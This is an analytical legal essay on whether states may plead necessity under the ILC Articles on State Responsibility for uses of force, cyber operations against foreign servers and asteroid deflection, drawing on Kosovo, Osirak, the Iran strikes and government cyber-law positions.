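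An emergency clause in a treaty does not always exclude the plea, however. The tribunals in Argentina's cases considered Article 25 even though the investment treaty had its own emergency clause. In its opinion on the wall, the ICJ left open whether a state could plead necessity under treaties that already deal with such situations. The Charter's drafters were thinking about wars, so one could argue that they did not mean to close off a remedy for industrial accidents, which they never considered.

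The Security Council may act on any "threat to the peace", not only on wars. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. By the same reasoning, it could declare a plant about to poison a city such a threat and authorise other states to intervene. The Charter therefore provides a procedure for using force against a danger that nobody intended.

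The Security Council procedure can fail because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A host state that is a permanent member, or has one as an ally, could block action until it was too late. This is the best practical argument for letting the plea cover force, but the veto is also the reason that doing so is hard to reconcile with the Charter. If a state could use force whenever the Council failed to act and plead necessity afterwards, the veto would no longer restrain any state that felt sufficiently threatened.

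The exclusion is therefore the stronger legal position, though no court has ruled on it. It is also more useful to a host state, which would only have to show that an attack on its plant was a use of force, not that it amounted to aggression. The acting state could still plead necessity for measures without force, such as sending in the unarmed engineers.

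## Kosovo in 1999 and the strikes on nuclear sites: force with and without the plea

In May 1999 Belgium told the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that necessity would excuse NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia if the judges thought it broke the prohibition of force. Israel and the United States did not use this argument when they bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, although those strikes are the closest precedents for destroying a dangerous project abroad, whether a reactor or an AI facility. Lawyers disagree about how much force Article 26 makes inexcusable, so it matters whether governments think the plea can cover a strike. The best evidence of their view is how they justify strikes they have just carried out.

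### Belgium's plea for the bombing of Yugoslavia

Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, which was part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In 1998 and early 1999 Yugoslav forces fighting Albanian insurgents also attacked civilians. In March 1999 the UN secretary-general reported that 211,000 people had fled their homes but were still inside the province. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March without the Security Council's authorisation and continued for 78 days. In late April Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the ICJ and asked it to order an immediate halt to the bombing.

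Belgium's counsel, Rusen Ergec, replied on 10 May. According to the transcript published by the International Court of Justice (1999), he first denied any breach. He said that the Security Council's resolutions on Kosovo gave NATO a legal basis, and that Article 2(4) covers only force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, which NATO had never questioned. Belgium pleaded necessity only "in the alternative", in case these arguments failed.

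Ergec defined a state of necessity as a cause that justifies breaking a binding rule to protect, from a grave and imminent peril, values higher than those the rule protects. Belgium did not accept that it had broken any rule, but he assumed for the sake of argument that it had broken the prohibition of force. The peril was the humanitarian catastrophe, which the Council had called "impending" in two resolutions. The higher values were the basic rights of the people of Kosovo, such as the right to life, and the security of the whole region. He argued that the bombing was proportionate because NATO aimed only at military and military-industrial targets.

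This was a loose version of the plea. Ergec cited draft Article 33, which protected only the acting state's own essential interests, and nobody was threatening Belgium. The ILC has since dropped that limit, so Belgium could meet this condition more easily today. Ergec's definition also left out the requirement that the breach be the only way to avert the peril. He described Yugoslavia's refusal to comply with the resolutions and sign a peace agreement, which bears on this requirement, but he never argued that bombing was the only way.

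Draft Article 33 also barred the plea for breaches of peremptory norms. Ergec did not mention this bar, though he could have argued that it covered only aggression. He pointed out instead that the rights NATO was protecting were themselves peremptory. This implies that one peremptory norm can give way to another that is more urgently at risk, but nothing in the ILC's draft allowed for that. When a state breaches a peremptory norm by torturing its citizens, other states may not help it or accept the results, but this does not entitle them to breach a different peremptory norm to stop it.

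No one in court tested the argument. Ergec complained on 12 May that Yugoslavia's counsel, Ian Brownlie, had "said not one word about the doctrine of necessity". That hearing lasted ten minutes, according to the transcript from the International Court of Justice (1999), and Ergec spent most of it on whether the Court had jurisdiction.

### The other NATO states and the Court's silence

Belgium was the only one of the ten NATO states sued by Yugoslavia to plead necessity. In *Legality of Use of Force (Yugoslavia v. United States of America)* (1999), before the International Court of Justice, the US State Department's legal adviser, David Andrews, said four factors justified the bombing: the catastrophe in Kosovo, the danger to neighbouring countries, Yugoslavia's violations of humanitarian and human rights law, and the Security Council's resolutions. He did not explain which legal rule they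 satisfied. The American team then argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, because the United States had joined the Genocide Convention on condition that no state could sue it under the treaty without its consent.

The European governments also said little about the law on force. Kritsiotis (2000), in *The Kosovo Crisis and Nato's Application of Armed Force*, reports that Germany called the bombing a last resort to stop massive human rights violations, and that France and Italy declined to discuss the merits. France added that it associated itself completely with the other respondents' arguments. Belgium had pleaded necessity earlier that afternoon, so France arguably adopted the plea, but such a general remark is weak evidence of what a government believes.

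In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of Use of Force (Yugoslavia v. United Kingdom)* (1999), Britain argued that it did not yet have to defend the bombing. Its agent, Sir Franklin Berman, called it "an astonishing claim" that a state must prove its defence at a hearing on interim orders. But Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, did defend the bombing in the UK Parliament (1999) on 25 May, saying that NATO had acted "out of overwhelming humanitarian necessity" and that its action was already justifiable under international law. Despite the word "necessity", she was claiming that the law permitted the bombing, whereas a state that pleads necessity under Article 25 starts from the position that the law forbade what it did.

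Williams and Scharf (2000) say in *NATO Intervention on Trial* that NATO's members never articulated a legal justification. They overlook Belgium, but their explanation, that every available argument had a drawback, is plausible for the other members. A right of humanitarian intervention, for instance, might have encouraged other countries to invade their neighbours for less altruistic reasons.

On 2 June 1999 the Court refused to order a halt to the bombing, by twelve votes to four in Belgium's case, because it saw no apparent basis for jurisdiction. A week later Baroness Symons told the UK Parliament (1999) that the decision did not address whether the use of force was legal. The judges dropped the cases against the United States and Spain at once. The other eight were still pending in April 2004, when the Court opened hearings on whether it could consider them (RFE/RL 2004).

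In December 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that it could not hear the cases. Yugoslavia, by then called Serbia and Montenegro, had not been a member of the United Nations when it sued in 1999, and so had no right to bring them. Belgium had raised the same point about membership in 1999. It won on procedure, and the judges never considered its plea of necessity.

### Excusing force without justifying it

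Ergec wrote that necessity "justifies" a violation. Jure Vidmar, a professor of international law at Maastricht, thinks "excuses" is the better word and would make room for the plea. In *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility* (2015), he proposes that necessity can sometimes excuse an unlawful use of force but can never justify it.

He borrows an example from another lawyer, Vaughan Lowe. A legal system can permit emergency drivers to exceed the speed limit on the way to hospital, or it can keep the limit for everyone and decline to prosecute a driver who had a good reason to break it. The permission is a justification, so a driver who uses it has done nothing wrong. Declining to prosecute is an excuse, because the driver has still broken the law. Lowe argues that a permission may lead to more speeding because it weakens the rule itself.

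Vidmar argues in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* that self-defence, Security Council authorisation and the host state's consent are justifications, whereas necessity is an excuse. He would therefore treat humanitarian intervention without the Council's authorisation as always unlawful but occasionally excusable. He takes the same view of striking first against a threat, and of attacking an armed group in a country whose government is unable to control it. *State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings* also prefers the plea of necessity to self-defence as a basis for such attacks on armed groups.

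Suppose the acting state's soldiers overpower two guards and drain the cracked chemical tank. Under Vidmar's proposal, the host state could rightly say that the operation broke the prohibition of force. The acting state would admit the breach, ask other governments to accept that the alternative was worse, and hope to escape some or all of the responsibility.

The main advantage of excusing an illegal strike is that the prohibition on force stays as strict as before. Customary law changes when states break a rule, claim a right to do so, and other states accept the claim. Vidmar argues that if everyone agrees that a strike was illegal but excusable, nobody can cite it later as evidence of a new exception.

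The wording of the 2001 Articles is against Vidmar's view that necessity removes responsibility for an act, not its wrongfulness. Article 25 treats necessity as a ground for "precluding the wrongfulness" of an act. Article 26 uses the same language to provide that nothing in that chapter precludes the wrongfulness of breaching a peremptory norm. Read strictly, the plea removes wrongfulness, and Article 26 forbids that for such a breach. If the phrase means removing responsibility in Article 25, it should mean the same in Article 26, which would forbid that too. Vidmar's view works only if the phrase is read loosely in Article 25 and strictly in Article 26.

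Vidmar assumes that any unjustified use of force breaches a peremptory norm, and he accepts that Article 26 stops other states from releasing the wrongdoer from responsibility for it. He argues that states have nevertheless excused some illegal uses of force in practice, and his evidence is how they treated the results of that force.

Under Article 41 of the 2001 Articles, states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. Only Turkey recognised Northern Cyprus, which declared independence in 1983 under the protection of Turkish troops, and only a handful of states have joined Russia in recognising its 2014 annexation of Crimea. But 28 states recognised Bangladesh within weeks of the Pakistani army's surrender in December 1971, although it had gained independence through an unauthorised Indian invasion, and it joined the United Nations in 1974.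 In June 1999 the Security Council itself set up an international administration that separated Kosovo from Serbia's control, and by 2015, 108 states had recognised Kosovo as independent. Vidmar concludes that governments saw the interventions in Bangladesh and Kosovo as the lesser evil and waived the usual consequence of non-recognition. He thinks they were free to do so because the duty not to recognise is not itself peremptory.

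This is good evidence that states treat some illegal uses of force more leniently than others, but weak evidence for the plea. States set aside their own duty not to recognise the outcome, not the responsibility of India or NATO for the attacks. Vidmar concedes that it would be "too far-fetched" to say that NATO's members were released from that responsibility. Governments could also recognise Bangladesh without forming a view on necessity, and may have done so simply because Pakistan's army had gone and a new state was functioning.

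Vidmar also faces an objection from Anthea Roberts, who doubts that excuses for breaking the law can stay separate from the law itself. A national court decides whether the speeding driver had a good reason, but international law usually has no such court, and what states tolerate can become law. Roberts notes that governments presented Kosovo as a unique case that set no precedent, and that people who want looser rules on force have cited it as a precedent ever since. Vidmar replies that systematically separating excuses from justifications would prevent this, but he admits that the lack of courts with compulsory jurisdiction remains a serious problem.

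A court could reach much the same result more simply. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ imposed nothing on Britain beyond declaring its minesweeping unlawful. A court that sympathised with the raid on the chemical plant could likewise hold the acting state responsible and order modest reparation, or none beyond the finding itself. Article 26 would not prevent this, since the act would remain wrongful. But the acting state could not count on such leniency in advance, and it would have no defence to offer the host state in the meantime.

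### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that it had exercised its right of self-defence, because Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons and Israel would be their target. It added that it had to act before the reactor started up, since bombing it later could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

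The Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American view at the time that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the military capacity to injure another state was not enough to justify force against it.

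### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025. Israel's UN ambassador passed on an explanation from the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar wrote that Israel faced an "existential and imminent threat", that diplomacy had failed, and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. He called the operation a last resort.

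These are nearly the conditions of Article 25: an essential interest, a grave and imminent peril, and no other way to avert it. But Sa'ar did not plead necessity. He used the language of self-defence, writing of defending Israel and thwarting imminent Iranian attacks, though he did not cite Article 51 of the Charter. Israel's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, writing in the magazine JUSTICE, called the operation a new phase of an armed conflict already under way.

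The United States joined in on 22 June and bombed nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), Dorothy Shea based the strikes on collective self-defence of Israel under Article 51. She too wrote that peaceful measures had been exhausted.

Iran called the Israeli attacks aggression and a flagrant breach of Article 2(4) in a letter to the United Nations (United Nations, 2025). In its answer to the American letter, it said that the Charter does not allow force against possible future threats, and it relied on the Security Council's 1981 resolution on Osirak (United Nations, 2025). The Council met but, unlike in 1981, condemned nobody. Because the United States holds a veto there, this is weak evidence of what most members thought of the law.

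### Iran, from February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a much larger campaign, whose opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader (D'Alessandra, 2026). Michael Waltz claimed both individual and collective self-defence in the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026). He described the campaign as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and listed hostile acts going back to the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Israel sent its own letter the same day and, according to Meletis (2026), also invoked Article 51.

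L'Orient Today reported that Iran's ambassador told the Council the attacks met none of the criteria for self-defence. The critic writing in Just Security, who has helped draft such letters for the US government, agrees. He finds no prior armed attack by Iran that would justify the campaign and no imminent threat. He also notes that Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted their military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

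The 2026 campaign is the least useful of these precedents for action against a dangerous project because its aims went beyond Iran's nuclear programme. A US statement of April 2026, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), lists the campaign's objectives as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and keeping Iran from nuclear weapons. A plea of necessity based on the danger from a nuclear programme could not cover destroying the navy.

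### Why these governments argued self-defence

Pleading necessity would have spared Israel and the United States from having to identify an armed attack, which was their hardest problem. The simplest explanation for why they invoked self-defence instead is that they could make some argument about an armed attack anyway. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, and Iraq had never made peace with Israel after the war of 1948. Self-defence also suited the United States because Article 51 allows a state to fight in defence of another that asks for help. The plea of necessity has no equivalent, so the United States would have had to show that Iran's programme endangered its own essential interests or those of the whole international community.

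Article 26 must also have discouraged governments from pleading necessity. Government lawyers know that most of their colleagues think the plea can never excuse a strike, and draft Article 33 already contained the same bar in 1981. But Article 26 is unlikely to be the whole reason governments avoid the plea, because they sometimes use arguments that most lawyers reject. Every member of the Security Council rejected Israel's claim of self-defence over Osirak, yet Israel used a similar argument again in 2025, and Belgium pleaded necessity despite the bar.

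The risk of owing compensation is a weaker explanation for claiming self-defence rather than necessity. A state that acts lawfully in self-defence owes the attacker nothing, while one that pleads necessity may have to pay for material losses under Article 27. A nuclear programme costs billions of dollars, so a government that destroyed one would have reason to avoid that liability. But customary law does not clearly require payment, and Argentina pleaded necessity while denying that it owed anything. Israel claimed self-defence, yet the Security Council still considered Iraq entitled to redress, which Israel never paid.

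The plea's implied admission of a breach probably mattered more. In the Danube case, Hungary was admitting that it had stopped work on a dam. A government that pleaded necessity for an air strike would be admitting that it had violated the Charter's most important rule, the ban on the use of force, while the operation was still under way and it was asking other countries for help.

Such an admission would also affect the state's allies. Under the 2001 Articles, a state that knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible for that help. Spain and Britain worried about complicity even though the United States insisted that it was acting lawfully. They could hardly have offered their bases to a government that admitted it was breaking the law, even for a good reason.

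Belgium avoided this problem by pleading in the alternative, arguing that it had done nothing wrong and, if it had, that necessity excused it. Lawyers often do this in court, but a state that did so in a letter to the Security Council would seem to be admitting that its first argument was weak.

Reporting rules also influence which defence states raise. Article 51 requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, but no rule requires them to report an act of necessity. A state that writes to the Council after a strike is therefore usually making an Article 51 report, which covers only self-defence. This does not explain Israel's choice in 1981, since it defended the Osirak raid in open debate, where it could have raised any defence.

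### Whether custom allows the plea for force

Belgium's pleas over the Congo and Kosovo are the only known pleas of necessity for the use of force since 1945. Belgium made the Kosovo plea as a fallback, without admitting any breach, and left out the rule that necessity cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm. Yugoslavia did not answer the plea, and the Court did not rule on it. Other governments had little occasion to accept or reject it, so their failure to object is very weak evidence that they accepted it.

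The silence about necessity over Osirak and Iran is not strong evidence against the plea either. A state can use the defence it thinks is better without conceding that another is unavailable. Iran and the members of the Council had no reason to discuss necessity when nobody was pleading it.

Kosovo is stronger evidence because neither established exception to the prohibition on force was available. Nobody had attacked a NATO member, and the Security Council had not authorised force. If governments had believed that the plea could cover force, they would have had good reason to use it here, but nine of the ten respondents did not. This is partly because their lawyers only needed to defeat jurisdiction. However, ministers also had to defend the bombing in parliaments and at the United Nations, where they spoke of humanitarian catastrophe and claimed that the action was lawful. Britain came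 closest to the plea when it cited "overwhelming humanitarian necessity", but even it was asking for an exception to the prohibition rather than an excuse for breaking it.

Vidmar tries to find more precedents for necessity by arguing that lawyers have often mistaken acts of necessity for self-defence. The ILC likewise reclassified the *Caroline* incident as a case of necessity. Such reclassification may help clarify the concepts, but it cannot create custom, which depends on what the states themselves believed. If Israel believed that it was defending itself at Osirak, calling the raid an act of necessity does not change that belief.

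Anyone who claims that customary international law allows states to plead necessity for the use of force must show state practice, and there is hardly any. A Dutch Expert Group that considered whether the government should promote humanitarian intervention as a new legal basis for force found only two firmly accepted exceptions to the prohibition, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. A state that pleaded necessity for bombing a foreign reactor would have to persuade other governments to accept an argument that even the states with the most reason to try it have avoided.

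## Cyber operations: necessity for interference short of force

Israel and the United States did not plead necessity for bombing Iran, but at least nine governments have stated in writing that the plea could excuse actions they take to defend their computer networks. Disabling a computer abroad usually interferes with the host state's sovereignty without amounting to force, so Article 26 does not rule out the plea. The governments' statements also cover interference inside another country, which the Danube and Argentine cases did not.

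### Why cyber defence revived the plea

Attackers usually control malicious software inside a victim's network through servers they have rented or broken into in other countries. The government of a country hosting such a server may not know about it, and the attacker may be a criminal gang, an intelligence service, or one posing as the other.

*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) describes a hypothetical case in Norway. The pressure in a gas pipeline starts to swing wildly, and technicians expect the pipeline to burst within hours. They find malicious software in the control system and trace its commands to a server near Moscow. They cannot tell who owns the server, but they could destroy it remotely.

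Norway could not take countermeasures because it could not show that Russia had broken an obligation, either by directing the attack or by knowingly tolerating it. Self-defence would require an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a private group acting alone can commit one. But Norway could plead necessity without knowing who the attacker was.

Investigators have become better at identifying attackers, but Lahmann points out that identification still takes time. Proving that a government directed a private group is harder than tracing the traffic. He expects the plea of necessity to matter most to smaller states, which cannot watch their adversaries' networks continuously.

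A state that has identified its attacker may need the plea too. Countermeasures excuse a breach only towards the state that did wrong. If the attack runs through a server in an uninvolved country, or if shutting the server down cuts off users elsewhere, the acting state is also responsible to countries that did nothing wrong. Schaller makes this point in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, although he is wary of the plea. But Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, think the plea often gives a sounder legal basis than self-defence or countermeasures for responding to serious attacks.

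### What governments have said

The table draws on CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a compilation by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and on a 2026 paper by the Government of Slovenia.

| Government | Year | What the plea could cover | Cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 | Serious and imminent danger below the level of an armed attack | The response must stay peaceful |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Threats to electricity, water or banking; loss of nearly the whole internet | The threat must be objectively verifiable; inconvenience is not enough |
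| Germany | 2021 | Threats to certain critical infrastructure; serious physical harm to citizens | States should keep trying to identify who is responsible |
| Japan | 2021 | No examples | The conditions of Article 25 apply |
| Norway | 2021 | Attacks that run through a third country | The broken obligation must have less weight or urgency |
| Switzerland | 2021 | No examples | The exception is narrow |
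| Sweden | 2022 | No examples | The plea will "only rarely be available" |
| Czech Republic | 2024 | Damage that need not be physical | There must be no other real possibility |
| Slovenia | 2026 | Threats to electricity, food, water, railways, social benefits or public health | The plea fails if the state contributed to the situation |

Norway's statement in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) is the most concrete. Norway says that if an attack uses infrastructure in a third country, the victim may under certain conditions launch its own cyber operation to disrupt or destroy the attack, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. The victim does not have to attribute the attack to any state.

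Germany says that the more an interest matters to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be. Article 25 contains no such sliding scale. Germany and the Czech Republic also say that a state may act before it knows how much damage an attack will do.

Some governments need the plea less because they think minor intrusions break no rule. The New Zealand Government's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) lists countermeasures and self-defence among the available responses but not necessity. New Zealand holds that sovereignty does not forbid necessary defensive measures "with minimally destructive effects". Britain goes further and denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. While the ILC was drafting the 2001 Articles, Britain also warned that the plea would be open to "very serious abuse".

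Thailand takes nearly the opposite view of sovereignty. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, Thailand's July 2025 position treats cyber operations as wrongful even when they fall short of force. On that view, a state that disabled a Thai server to protect itself would need a legal excuse. CADE reports that South Korea's 2025 position stresses countermeasures because anonymous attackers leave their victims at a disadvantage.

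South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 32 countries with published positions by June 2025, but CCDCOE quotes only eight on necessity. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes a survey of the positions that NATO members had published by early 2026. The survey lists a narrow plea of necessity among the responses these allies recognise, but cautions that silence on an issue does not mean agreement.

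The nine statements supply some of what Sloane found missing from the case for Article 25, because they express governments' own view that the law allows the plea. But eight of the nine governments are European, and the statements are not state practice. In 2017 Schaller knew of no state that had invoked the plea over a cyber incident. In 2023 Lahmann still found little practice of any kind, and most of it concerned economic disputes.

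### The Tallinn Manual rule

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of international lawyers invited by CCDCOE, does not bind states, but many governments draw on it. Under Rule 26, a state may plead necessity when it responds to a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, if the response is the "sole means of safeguarding it".

The rule is worded as a permission, whereas Article 25 begins by saying that a state may not invoke necessity. The rule also omits the conditions on other states' interests and on the acting state's own contribution to the situation. Both conditions appear in the Manual's commentary, so Schaller finds no real difference in substance. But an official who read only the rule during an emergency would miss those conditions.

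The Manual leaves open whether the plea of necessity can ever cover the use of force. Most of the experts thought an uninjured state may not take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, and they were divided over whether it may help the victim take its own.

Lahmann argues that the plea of necessity should be open only to a state that is itself in an emergency. On his view, if Norway could not break into the server near Moscow but the United States already had the code to do so, the United States could not itself plead necessity.

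It is less clear whether the United States could give Norway the code. Helping is unlawful only if the act being helped is wrongful, and Article 25 removes wrongfulness, so Lahmann thinks the text favours allowing help. On Vidmar's view, necessity merely excuses an unlawful act, so the United States would be assisting a wrong.

### Disabling a server that is attacking hospitals

Suppose malicious software is spreading through the acting state's hospitals, locking patient records and shutting down monitors in intensive care. The software receives commands from a server in a commercial data centre in the host state. Several hundred small businesses run their websites from the same server. Neither government knows who is behind the attack. The acting state's cyber agency has found a way into the server and can stop the program that sends the commands.

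The agency's intrusion would probably breach the host state's sovereignty. Slovenia, for example, treats intentionally causing a loss of functionality, even temporarily, as a violation.

Patients' lives are clearly an essential interest. The danger is also realistic, since the WannaCry attack of 2017, which Arimatsu and Schmitt attribute to North Korea, disrupted medical care in Britain. The peril is easy to prove because the monitors are already failing. If the software were dormant in the hospitals' computers, the acting state would need evidence that someone was about to activate it.

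It would be harder to show that disabling the server was the only way. Lahmann says a state must first try defensive measures on its own networks, such as disconnecting the affected parts, fixing the flaw the attackers used and restoring data from backups. If the wards can work safely on paper for two days while technicians do this, the plea fails, however expensive and unpleasant those days are. But if patients would die because the hospitals were disconnected, the plea does not fail just because disconnecting them is possible.

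The acting state should normally also contact the host state. A 2021 report by a UN group of government experts says that a victim should notify the state from which the activity comes. Lahmann would excuse a state from this only if there were strong signs that contact would be futile or make matters worse, for instance because the host state's own intelligence service seemed to be running the server. The acting state could also call the company that owns the server, which may switch off its own machine without breaking any international obligation. If the company can do this within an hour and the hospitals can cope for that long, the acting state cannot plead necessity.

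Lahmann suggests that courts should give the benefit of the doubt to a government that followed an emergency plan with gradually more intrusive steps, even if later analysis showed that a milder measure would have worked. Article 25 does not provide for such a presumption, and the ICJ gave Hungary no such latitude. A record of what the agency tried, and when, would still be good evidence.

He also thinks the "only way" condition is easier to apply to cyber attacks than to economic crises, because an attack usually has a single source. That is true of the hospital example. But if the attackers had twenty servers in ten countries, disabling any one of them would achieve little, and the acting state, like Argentina, would have to defend one measure out of many.

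Losing a few hundred business websites on the same server for a day does not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state, so it would not defeat the plea. But the plea would not cover needless disruption, so the agency should stop only the harmful program if it can.

The result would be different if the server also ran the host state's ambulance dispatch system. The acting state would then be protecting its own patients by endangering the host state's, and its plea would probably fail. The agency may not know what else depends on a foreign machine, so it has to find out as much as the time allows. Schaller warns that shutting down infrastructure that a whole region relies on could harm many countries at once.

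If no treaty excludes the plea and the two states are not at war, the remaining condition is that the acting state did not contribute to the situation of necessity. Its hospitals may have been running software that nobody had updated, for example, but the Tallinn Manual says that a mere failure to take preventive measures does not bar the plea.

Lahmann disagrees, because governments have repeatedly accepted that they should protect critical infrastructure. He would deny the plea to a state whose complete negligence caused the emergency, but not to one that took precautions reasonable for its means. This seems the better reading of "substantial" contribution, and it does not penalise countries for being poor. A state would more clearly have contributed substantially if its own intelligence service had written the malicious software and lost control of it.

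Once the hospitals are safe, the agency must remove its code and give up its access to the server. The plea would no longer cover staying to watch for the attackers' return. The agency should also choose a method that the server's owner can reverse. Norway and the Netherlands both describe necessity as temporary non-compliance, which fits pausing a program better than destroying a machine. The acting state might also have to compensate the businesses under Article 27.

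The acting state's plea would therefore have a good chance of success if the hospitals were already failing, the host state and the company had not responded, and the agency had stopped only the harmful program.

### Where interference becomes force

Most lawyers think the plea of necessity cannot excuse any use of force, so it matters when disabling a computer counts as one. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that every state that has addressed the question looks at an operation's consequences, not its tools. Many use a "scale and effects" test, which the ICJ developed in 1986 to identify armed attacks. Under this test, a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. The 55 members of the African Union have endorsed this comparison.

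States agree that cyber operations causing substantial injury or extensive damage are uses of force. Poland's example is permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hacking a railway network to make trains collide. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, would probably qualify. Slovenia says that minor disruption alone is not force.

Between these extremes, states disagree about whether operations that break nothing and injure nobody count as force. France says that physical damage is not required and considers factors such as the operation's origin, its target and how far it intruded. The Tallinn Manual lists more factors, of which only severity can be decisive alone. It considers a definitive answer impossible because there is too little state practice.

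Economic harm is the most disputed basis for treating a cyber operation as force. The Netherlands and Denmark do not rule out that an operation with very serious financial effects could be force. Norway says more firmly that sabotaging a state's banking system, with widespread economic effects, may be force. Before cyber operations existed, states generally accepted that economic measures such as sanctions were not force.

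Stopping one program on the server in the hospital example would almost certainly not be force. Making the server overheat until its parts burned out is a less clear case. Slovenia says that operations causing physical damage would ordinarily be force, while the United States refers to "significant destruction", and one ruined server probably would not be that. If the server controlled the host state's power grid, shutting it down might be force even if no equipment broke. The shutdown would also seriously impair an essential interest of the host state, so the plea would probably fail whether or not it was force.

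A government that defines force broadly can condemn more of the attacks against it as uses of force, but it also limits its own use of the plea. Norway has endorsed necessity in the most concrete terms, including for operations that "destroy" an attack, but it also has one of the broader definitions of force, which it would have to apply to its own response.

### Whether a rare plea would become routine

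Schaller mainly objects that the plea is unusually easy to abuse in cyberspace. Attacks are frequent and fast, and their sources are hard to identify, so a government that wants to interfere with foreign computers can nearly always point to some emergency. The target state may not know that the intrusion was defensive and may retaliate. If this happened often, he argues, the plea could endanger international peace.

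Japan's 2025 active cyber defence law shows how interference with foreign servers could become routine government work. According to *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, the law lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter and neutralise computers that attackers use, but only when a rapid response is necessary to prevent or limit a serious incident. An independent board will monitor the government's operations.

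The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that Japanese police are allowed to act before any malicious activity has taken place. Japan cannot use its own law to excuse its actions towards the country where a server is located. If it pleaded necessity for disabling a server that had not yet done anything, it would have to prove that an attack was imminent. Showing only that hackers controlled the server would not be enough.

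Automation makes the objection stronger. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa considered it highly problematic for software to launch counter-operations under the plea without human involvement. She doubted that such systems could limit their response to what was necessary and proportionate. Software has become far more capable since then, but the need to ask the host state for help remains. A system that strikes back within seconds would skip that step unless its designers had built it in.

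The main reply is that the conditions of Article 25 already exclude routine use. Most attacks threaten money or data rather than an essential interest, and victims can usually deal with them on their own networks. Lahmann's proposals would make the conditions easier to check, because a government that had no emergency plan or had not tried to contact the host state would find it hard to defend its conduct.

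This reply is only partly convincing, because governments conduct many cyber operations in secret. A state that never admits to disabling a server never has to prove that it met the conditions, and the host state may not find out who did it. The plea restrains a government only if its own lawyers apply the conditions beforehand or if someone exposes the operation later.

However, rejecting the plea would not necessarily produce more restraint. New Zealand and Britain can argue that some intrusions break no rule. A state that takes this view does not have to prove a grave peril, show that it had no alternative or consider compensation. The plea is stricter because it treats the intrusion as something that needs an excuse.

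Schaller proposes that states agree on procedures for cyber emergencies, as they did for oil pollution after the *Torrey Canyon*. The UN has had a permanent forum for such talks, the Global Mechanism, since its previous working group finished in July 2025. According to a UN transcript, Switzerland told the forum on behalf of 33 states, including Norway and Sweden, that clarifying how international law applies in cyberspace would be central to the forum's work. A duty to notify the host state, with an exception for extreme urgency like the one in the 1969 convention, would be an obvious place to start.

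## Deflecting an asteroid: necessity planned in advance

Governments' statements on cyber operations describe in general terms when a state might plead necessity. For asteroids, a group of lawyers with an official mandate has examined one particular breach, exploding a nuclear device in space to push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth, before anyone has had a reason to commit it. Astronomers can also publish the probability of an impact as a percentage. In early 2025 that probability rose for weeks for one asteroid and then fell sharply, so one can ask on what day, if any, a peril of this kind became "grave and imminent".

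### The advisory group and the nuclear option

In 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. More than 1,000 people went to hospital, most of them cut by flying glass. Space agencies then set up two bodies on the recommendation of the UN committee on outer space (Byers and Boley 2023, *Planetary Defence*). The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) pools observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), whose members are 18 space agencies, plans possible responses, but neither body can order a state to do anything.

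SMPAG set up a working group on legal issues in 2016, and the group reported in 2020. According to a summary that SMPAG (2021) gave to the UN, the members wrote as individual experts, not for their governments. They called several of their points "tentative and debatable" because states had hardly ever faced these questions.

A slight change of speed, made years ahead, is enough to deflect an asteroid without blowing it up, because it will then cross the Earth's path when the Earth is elsewhere. A spacecraft can ram the asteroid, as NASA showed in 2022 by changing the orbit of the small asteroid Dimorphos. A heavy spacecraft could fly beside it and pull it very slowly by gravity. A nuclear device exploded nearby would turn part of the surface to vapour, and the escaping material would push the rest.

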